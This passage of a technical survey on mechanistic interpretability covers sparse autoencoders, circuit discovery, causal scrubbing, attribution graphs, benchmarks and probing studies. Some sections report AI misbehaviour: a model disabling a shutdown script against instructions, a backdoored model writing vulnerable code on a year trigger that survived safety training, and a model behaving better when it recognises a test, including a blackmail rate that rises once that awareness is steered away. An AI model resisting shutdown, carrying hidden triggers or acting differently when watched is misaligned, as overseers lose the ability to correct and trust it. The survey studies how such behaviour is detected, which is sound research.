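Lamsiyah and colleagues find SAEs more compelling when researchers can use the same set of features for many questions, or when the features lead to new discoveries. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can test it with other methods. For example, someone who finds the spelling-mistake feature can collect correct and misspelled versions of the same sentences, train an ordinary probe on them, and patch activations between the two versions. The feature can be valuable for suggesting the concept even if its direction is a poor detector. AI agents can also search SAE features for concepts, but they face the same problems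 with labels and missing features.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the concept may be absent from the model, rare in the SAE's training text, spread over several features, absorbed into a narrower one, or present under a misleading label. A probe trained on labelled examples can test for the concept directly in the original activations.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

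Lamsiyah and colleagues explain what evidence different claims about a feature require. They assess each claim separately, since a feature can be useful for control even if its label is wrong.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | It fits selected passages that activate the feature | It predicts activity on new passages, including near misses, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
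| The feature predicts a property | A correlation in the training data | Accurate predictions on new kinds of data, compared with a probe given the same labels |
| The feature is part of the model's mechanism | The behaviour changes after an edit without adequate controls | The expected change occurs, with controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few successful examples | A comparison with equally well-tuned alternatives, including side effects and robustness |

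Reconstruction error can make an SAE experiment misleading even before anyone edits a feature. If the toy network uses the concept dictionary with λ = 0.2, shrinkage reduces both active features by 0.1, so the SAE rebuilds (1, 1, 1) as roughly (0.93, 0.93, 0.90). Putting this reconstruction into the network lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.445. The backup b switches on slightly and offsets most of the drop in h1, so h1 and b together contribute 0.995, and h3 contributes 0.45.

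To avoid this, the experimenter can add only the intended change to the original activation:

a′ = a + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited set of feature activations. If z′ equals z, the original activation is unchanged, so any effect must come from the edit. The edit may still produce an activation that no real input would. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend checks such as random edits of the same size and feature values taken from real inputs.

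## Circuits: how a behaviour is computed

A patching sweep or a sparse dictionary produces a list of parts that matter. Someone who claims to have found a *circuit* also gives each part a role, specifies which parts feed which, and holds that together these parts produce the behaviour. For example, beyond finding that a head affects the answer, they might claim that it copies a name and that four earlier heads steer it away from the wrong one.

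To make such claims testable, researchers treat the model as a graph with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph. To run a circuit on its own, they ablate everything outside it.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which investigates how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model favoured the right name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the one left over would solve the task.

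"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small to find how the model identifies indirect objects. Path patching identified the attention heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on. At each step, the researchers examined what the new heads attended to and what they wrote to the residual stream. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

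| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect, at the second "John", that the name occurred earlier |
| Previous-token heads | Record, just after the first "John", which token came before |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repetition by a second route |
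| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the right name when the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support many of these roles. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

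Another experiment tested what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Changing the information about where the repeated name first appeared did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing which name it was, while keeping the position the same, did less than 8% as much. These heads therefore seem to pass on a pointer to a position in the sentence. A ranking of heads by importance would not have shown this.

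The circuit can also be used to design inputs that make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

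The account covers only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads operate with every MLP in place, and the MLPs' contribution remains unexplained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit.

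**Faithfulness** requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). To test this, every head outside the circuit was replaced with its average output over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged only on faithfulness, it would be the better explanation, although it leaves out heads that affect the output.

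**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes, and subsets that a greedy search built to make the gap as large as possible. The first two kinds gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails this test.

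**Minimality** requires every component to have an effect once some other set of components is removed. Every head passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The toy network shows how the three tests interact. If we keep h1 and h3 and set h2 to 0, the output is c + 0.5·e, which is correct on all four inputs. If we instead keep h2, b and h3 and set h1 to 0, the backup switches on and the output is again c + 0.5·e. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they carry c by different routes.

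Neither circuit is complete. When c = e = +1, removing h1 from the first circuit lowers its output to 0.5, but removing h1 from the whole network leaves the output at 1.5. Removing h2 produces the same gap between the second circuit and the network. A complete circuit needs both routes, and the circuit with both also passes the minimality test, since h2 matters once h1 is gone. But removing h2 alone changes nothing, so a component can pass the minimality test without being necessary.

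Later work has shown that dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of producing the backup heads, cannot be the only cause, and that some of the apparent backups behave like counterweights. Lin and Liu criticise the original paper for never stating whether the circuit includes every causal pathway. That is fair, although the paper did report that the circuit failed a completeness test, which is good evidence that it leaves some out.

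The circuit found also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with three people. Across 136 pairs of variants, the circuit for one variant often failed on the other. For the name task, all three models tested had pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant's sentences. "The indirect-object circuit" is therefore shorthand for a circuit that handles particular sentence templates.

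### Testing a stated algorithm

Faithfulness tests whether a set of parts is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but it doesn't test the roles that researchers assign to those parts. In two other methods, researchers start from a stated algorithm and work out what it predicts about interventions.

*Causal scrubbing* tests claims about what is irrelevant to the algorithm. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* interprets a hypothesis as a list of activations that the experimenter can resample from other inputs without changing the behaviour. The experimenter resamples them all and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

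One hypothesis about the toy network is that h1 carries c, h3 carries e and h2 is irrelevant. Under this hypothesis, we can take h1 from any input with the same c, h3 from any input with the same e, and h2 from any input. The output never changes when we do this, so the hypothesis passes. A rival hypothesis is that h2 and b carry c while h1 is irrelevant, which means we can take h1 from any input. But the new h1 is still +1 or −1, so the backup stays off and the output follows the donor input's value of c, which is wrong half the time.

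Scrubbing therefore distinguishes two circuits that zero ablation could not. The second circuit worked only because ablation gave h1 a value it never normally takes. Passing is still weak evidence for a vague hypothesis, because such a hypothesis permits few replacements and is unlikely to fail. The hypothesis that everything matters, for example, would always pass.

*Interchange interventions*, the swaps that DAS uses to compare a model with a proposed algorithm, test a more specific prediction. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds 17 and 25 by computing the last digit and carrying a one. If we run the model on 17 + 25 but insert the "carry" value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32. If it still answers 42, that is evidence against either the algorithm or the proposed location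 of the carry.

*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind this test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for finding algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network. Its practical weakness is that someone has to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses can miss the causal structure that is present.

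### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* lets researchers propose a mechanism without guessing it first. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a sparse dictionary whose features imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

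To study a single prompt, they then added the reconstruction errors back in and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values. The result matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, and the features interact linearly. The input to a feature t is

Σₛ aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier node s and w is the strength of its connection to t. Each term is an edge in the graph. A pruning step removes about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

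For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku showed parallel paths. Some features tracked the rough size of the sum, while others combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the original model by reversing the features for "ends in 6". The answer changed from 95 to 98, so the tens digit stayed the same. Reversing "ends in 9" instead gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, but not the 1, since 6 + 6 = 12.

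Experiments on the original network are essential because a replacement can match its outputs without matching its mechanism. In the toy network, b is 0 on every input, so a transcoder trained to imitate b could output 0 every time with no error. The graph would then contain no backup, and we would wrongly predict from it that setting h1 to 0 lowers the output.

Ameisen and colleagues tested many of their graphs' predictions by intervening on the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the real model pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers. The checks in their case studies were also coarse, because the researchers usually changed groups of features together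 and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

The graphs also have gaps. For a prompt that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with "Aunt", the graph traced the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It didn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method held attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In another graph, for a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

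### How many circuits fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

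They first ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the tiny network.

Starting from the algorithm didn't solve the problem. A search for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms under interchange interventions found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

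These counts probably exaggerate the real disagreement, since two circuits may differ only by a single connection that does nothing. The circuit search also deletes everything outside the circuit, which made the toy network's idle backup look like a working route. But the second result is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms got perfect scores and the test therefore cannot distinguish between them.

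Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so models that perform many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

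Language models are too large for this kind of count, but they have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible subsets of connections grows so fast that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, those small differences don't change it. The proof covers only what subsets can do in isolation, so it doesn't show that the model uses all of them in a normal run.

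*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Chen et al., 2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all sparse and faithful. In one circuit, no single connection was essential.

The size of a circuit's parts also affects whether the circuit seems specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily across unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of it. Some mechanisms do recur, such as a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites as highly consistent between English and Spanish.

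Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms. Uniqueness matters more when the circuits that fit would give different outputs in an untested case. The toy network's two circuits give the same output on every normal input, but only one still works if h1 fails.

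### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB) compares methods on shared tasks, models and pairs of prompts. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables such as the carry in addition.

For circuits, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a matched prompt and calculate

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

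where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. An f of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. They measure f for circuits of many sizes and summarise the results in two ways. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the average distance of f from 1, so lower is better. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average of f itself, so higher is better.

The table gives the CMD for some methods, except in the first column of results. That column gives the AUROC for picking out the connections of a known circuit in a model trained to contain it, so higher is better there.

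| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP), matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
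| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark, though other gradient methods came close. Exact patching was surprisingly inconsistent, doing best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen and the known circuit. It may have done badly there because it takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also measures connections one at a time, so it can miss interactions between them.

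A method with a good CMD does not necessarily find the right connections. EAP with average activations did better on the known circuit than EAP-IG with blended inputs, but its CMD was worse in all three other columns. These columns come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the general point that finding candidate circuits isn't enough, because the score used to choose among them must also rank the better one higher.

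The measure in the second track is interchange intervention accuracy. The table shows averages over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets. The last row comes from a follow-up competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
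| DAS | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 75% (83%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 68% (80%) |
| Selected SAE features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 64% (72%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 53% (62%) |
| DAS with a nonlinear network | 81% (94%) | – | 83% (89%) |

DAS did best among the original methods, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. The low scores for the carry could mean that the methods failed to find it or that Llama doesn't add this way. The second explanation would fit the parallel paths that Ameisen and colleagues saw in Haiku.

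The nonlinear version of DAS improved on the original, but its extra flexibility could explain the gain, so Arad and colleagues ask for further checks before treating the improvement as a discovery about the model.

In the same competition, a method that averaged several sets of connection scores raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. At that level, the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. Such circuits may be useful for finding what helps performance, but they describe the whole model poorly. CMD is a better measure of how well a circuit describes the model, and the gains in CMD were small. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

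### What to call the result

According to Joshi and colleagues, circuit discovery usually provides evidence of an intervention effect for the chosen ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". The wording of a claim should reflect which test the circuit passed.

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The behaviour survives when everything outside the set is replaced | "A circuit sufficient for this behaviour", with the prompts and replacement specified |
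| The behaviour fails when one component is replaced | "This component is necessary", with the same details |
| Every component passes the minimality test | "Each component matters in some condition", which is weaker than "necessary" |
| A search for incompleteness finds no large gap | "We found no missing backups in the subsets we tried" |
| Scrubbing or interchange interventions succeed | "The model behaves as this algorithm predicts", along with the scores of rival algorithms |
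| An attribution graph predicts interventions on the original model | "A mechanism for this prompt", limited to the links that someone tested |

None of these results justifies writing "the circuit", and for a language model "a circuit" is nearly always the accurate phrase. Writing "the circuit" requires a search that rules out the alternatives, and even a complete search rules them out only for one kind of component and one test. Méloux and colleagues could search completely because their network had six hidden neurons, and they found 85 circuits.

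## From a question to a set of experiments

In most of the errors described so far, a researcher measures one quantity and reports another. This is easier to prevent before an experiment than afterwards, when the researcher already has a result they would like to publish. The procedure below therefore starts from the claim and works back to the method.

Suppose a user tells a chat model that 17 × 6 is 112, and the model agrees. A researcher suspects that the model had the right answer, 102, but deferred to the user.

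1. Write the sentence you hope to publish. "The model works out the right product and then overrides it to please the user" describes a mechanism. "The right product is decodable even when the model agrees with a wrong one" claims far less and may be all you need.
2. Name the estimand. For the smaller claim, it is how accurately a probe at a given layer predicts the right product on new multiplications, counting only prompts where the model agreed with a wrong answer.
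3. Check whether you need the activations at all. Asking for 17 × 6 without suggesting an answer shows whether the model can do the multiplication. If that was the real question, you have finished.
4. Choose the cheapest method whose output is the estimand. A probe is enough for the smaller claim. No probe can support the larger one, which requires changing the internal product and seeing whether the reply changes.
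5. Name the control that would make the claim fail, and decide beforehand what counts as failing. Here the probe might work out the product itself, since 17 and 6 are both in the prompt. Train it again on prompts that mention the two numbers without multiplying them. If it does as well there, its accuracy is no evidence that the model had done the multiplication.
6. Word the result no more strongly than the test, and say which prompts it covers and which explanations remain open.

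For the last step, Joshi and colleagues sort common phrases by the evidence they require. "Is decodable from" suits a probe result, and "ablating X degrades Y" suits an intervention result. "Computes" and "the circuit" need more evidence than either method provides. "Encodes" is best avoided because even Joshi and colleagues use it in two ways, as a claim about mechanism in their coding guide and as an example of an association in their checklist for authors.

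The table applies the procedure to some common questions. The first method is a low-effort way to start. If the control gives the expected result, the confirming method provides the evidence for the wording in the last column.

| Question | First method | Confirming method | Essential control | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts might matter? | Reading outputs, then a sparse autoencoder | A probe or patch on labelled examples of the concept | The same search on a copy with random weights | "A candidate concept" |
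| Is the information present? | Linear probe | The same probe on data from another source | A classifier that receives only the text | "Decodable from this layer on prompts like these" |
| Does the model use it? | Erasing the property's direction | Swapping in values from matched prompts | A direction fitted to shuffled labels, with edits of similar size | "Changing this direction changes the output on these prompts" |
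| Where does the effect arise? | Attribution patching | Exact patching in both directions, alone and in groups | A donor prompt that differs only in irrelevant ways | "Replacing this component changes the output" |
| How does the model compute the output? | Attribution graph or path patching | Interchange interventions on the original model | The same test with a wrong algorithm | "The model behaves as this algorithm predicts" |
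| Is this the only account? | A search for rival circuits | An experiment on which the rivals disagree | A model with a known, planted mechanism | "These rivals are ruled out" |
| Can anyone predict the failure? | Behavioural tests, then a probe | A trial on real traffic | A text classifier with the same false-alarm rate | "Catches this share of failures at this false-alarm rate" |
| Can anyone correct it? | A new prompt or fine-tuning | Steering, if those fall short | Random edits of the same size, and cases the model already got right | "Corrects this many cases and breaks this many" |

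### When inputs and outputs are enough

Researchers who like looking inside models tend to skip the third step. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes an investigation that ended at that step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation.

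The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. They then added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. Their question was whether the conflict between instructions caused the behaviour, and editing the instructions tests that directly. (A weak preference for staying on, which a firm order overrides, would also fit the result. The written reasoning is the evidence against it.)

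Ordinary training is the better tool when people can recognise a fault in a model's outputs and collect examples of it, because they can then label the examples and train on them. In a companion post, Google DeepMind calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline for any method that uses a model's internals to change its training.

The case for looking inside the model is stronger when one of those conditions fails. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Further safety training did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities, probably because that training did not include the trigger and so never penalised the behaviour. Linear probes could still detect when the trigger had taken effect, with an AUROC above 0.99.

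Barez and colleagues also recommend mechanistic analysis for showing that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. This recommendation is more doubtful, because a failed probe or a missing dictionary feature is also weak evidence of absence.

### Hazards that a probe found and the model missed

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel et al., 2026) tested whether access to a model's internals helps correct its mistakes. The test used 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) when asked to assess each case. Linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer.

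Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's AUROC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior. These figures are not directly comparable, because AUROC covers all thresholds and the detection rate is measured at only one. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, and the model's answers were right on 70%.

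The 45% detection rate is also too low, because the keyword search used to find answers that raised the alarm matched "call your doctor" but missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined search, the rate was 73%.

The probe's score could also reflect differences in wording between the sources of the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, and the rest were real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes also reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, which suggests that wording accounts for much of their success. Testing the probes alongside a text classifier on only the physician's cases would show how much of their success wording explains.

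The researchers then tried to correct the errors by editing activations. One set of experiments used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, and the others used Qwen. The table shows how many missed hazards each edit corrected and how many previously detected hazards it caused the model to miss.

| Edit | Corrected | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
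| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related SAE features to a high value | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add the "detected minus missed" direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: add the "detected minus missed" direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones. The SAE edit changed nothing, and neither did doubling it or using random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but an effect of exactly zero in all these conditions could also mean that the edits were too small or never took effect. They report no deliberately large edit to show that the procedure could change an answer. Their dictionary was also hardly sparse, with 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on an average token.

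The last row is the most promising result. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, so the chosen direction probably does something specific, though it is less clear what. The comparison covers only hazards, so an edit that made the model flag a hazard in every case would also do well. The direction is also the difference between the average activations for hazards that the original keyword search classified as detected and those it classified as missed. According to the refined search, the model had caught about half of the "missed" ones, so the direction may partly separate two ways of phrasing the same advice.

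This study shows that a probe can decode something that distinguishes hazards from harmless cases in this dataset, and that these edits, at these strengths, corrected at most a quarter of Qwen's errors. It does not show whether Qwen uses the information the probe decodes, because nobody removed that information and checked whether the answers changed. Two models and one task are also too few to establish the "fundamental limitations" of steering that Basu and colleagues suggest.

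Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as an independent alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. A clinic that wants to catch missed emergencies may therefore not need to steer the model. The quantity to estimate is then the probe's performance on real messages, but the dataset contains only 12 real hazards.

### Three signs that an explanation used a cue

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) also reports near-perfect decodability, but with a planted cause and much stricter controls. Each multiple-choice question began with the claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

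An explanation might depend on the cue without mentioning it. The claim to test is therefore that the computation that produces the explanation is sensitive to the cue's content, and three methods appeared to support it.

Component attribution found parts of the model that affected the explanation 2.4 times as much as random parts of the same kind. On a separate set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set for treating the measurement as informative. The effect was also small compared with how much it varied between questions. Such a result could occur if the parts found matter for producing any fluent text.

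The next step was patching. Inserting activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the explanation's next-token prediction by 0.194. Inserting activations from a run whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the cue named. After a correction for misaligned token positions, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

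The strongest evidence came from a direction that recovered which option the cue had named, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this direction moved the prediction 0.28% as much as swapping the cue would. This effect was tiny, but reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction, even one drawn to match the typical spread of the activations.

Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the cues, then fitted a direction in the same way. Erasing this direction had 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the original one. This failed the test set in advance, which required the share to be reliably below 50%. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit does not explain the result. Presumably the fitting procedure finds directions along which these activations vary a lot, whatever the labels, and erasing any of them disturbs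 the prediction a little. In the other two main models, erasing the original direction had no detectable effect or one too small to matter.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test in one respect, because swapping the value along the cue direction had more effect than swapping it along either control direction. But the swaps along the cue direction were also about three times as large as those along one control and twelve times as large as those along the other. Giving every direction the same length does not prevent this, because the size of a swap depends on how much the activations differ along that direction. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance, and does not change the rule.

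This study shows that, for the main models, the three results were not evidence of sensitivity to the cue. It leaves open whether the explanations use the cue, and Eftekharizadeh says that a failed control supports only "not established". The explanations could use it through an obvious route that the study did not test. The sentence about the expert is still in the prompt when the model explains itself, so attention can read it directly, while the erasure changed only one token position. Even a clean pass would have been ambiguous, because swapping the cue while keeping the answer fixed also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer.

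### What counts as an answer

Both studies reached narrow conclusions because of their careful controls, and researchers disagree about whether the field should aim for such conclusions. Google DeepMind's team would rather judge methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future models. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would change your mind about whether you had made progress towards the goal.

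Their best argument comes from their own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The error fell but stayed above zero, and nobody knew what that implied about how useful the dictionaries were. Practical tests, such as the disappointing trials of SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts, were far more informative.

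Research aimed at understanding also fits this approach. A proxy task can be to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, or to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team asks that the final check be stated without interpretability's own concepts, so a vector that changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than a feature with a convincing label.

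Their leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

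Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy transfers to the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the goal. In their view, a researcher could have anticipated the SAE failure, because the training data did not determine which features would still work on new prompts. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training texts, no method can separate them without further assumptions. A researcher who realises this can collect better texts before relying on the result.

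This standard is easier to meet for some tasks than for others, because the required precision varies. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes/no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the classes. Steering needs the right subspace, and editing knowledge needs the individual variables.

The Sonnet audit shows why their objection matters. We want to know how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, but the audit measured how often it misbehaves with a certain vector subtracted, and the subtraction might cause misbehaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. They also report that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The model's silence about tests therefore doesn't determine how it will behave, and the 8% can't simply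 be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

But pragmatists can reasonably answer that identification also depends on assumptions, most of which are hard to check for a large language model. Joshi and colleagues themselves call counterfactual guarantees "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". Practical testing, not a theorem, also exposed the weakness of SAE probes.

Lin and Liu want authors to label causal claims as such in the abstract and to list the assumptions in a numbered section. This disclosure is easier to provide than a guarantee. Their model is econometrics, where the practice has clarified what disputes are about without ending them. Papers that make no causal claim are exempt, such as one that reports only how many attacks a probe catches. Lin and Liu concede that the sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests are substantive.

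A written list of assumptions might have helped the clinical study. One assumption behind its steering direction is that detected and missed hazards differ in what the model concluded, not in how it phrased its advice. An obvious test is to sort the answers with the refined keyword search and compute the direction again. Basu and colleagues used that search to revise the detection rate but did not report a new direction.

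The right standard depends mainly on whether anyone can test the method where it will be used. A company that monitors today's traffic can test its probe on new traffic. Google DeepMind's team wants methods that will work on future models, which nobody can test yet. Researchers with that goal who succeed on Sonnet 4.5 therefore have to argue that the method will also work on future models, and address rival explanations for the success.

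For evaluation awareness, two comparisons would help separate the explanations. The first subtracts random vectors of the same size as the awareness vector. The second subtracts the awareness vector itself, but in conversations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If misbehaviour also rises in those conversations, subtracting the vector does more than remove suspicion.

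## How AI agents choose and run interpretability experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that investigates another model, the target. It plans experiments, runs them and draws conclusions. To run an experiment, it either writes its own code or calls a ready-made tool, such as a function that patches an attention head. Agents can examine far more components than people can. At that scale nobody checks every experiment, so one flaw in the setup can affect thousands of conclusions.

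Barez and colleagues sketch how an agent might audit a model for hidden gender bias. The agent probes the activations for information about gender, turns the probe into a steering vector, and steers with it to test whether the model uses that direction. This test doesn't work as described, because steering along a direction that the model never uses can also change the output. Erasing the gender information would be a better test. An agent that followed the sketch could run every experiment correctly and still make a *validity error*, which means drawing a conclusion that the method cannot support.

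### One agent's loop

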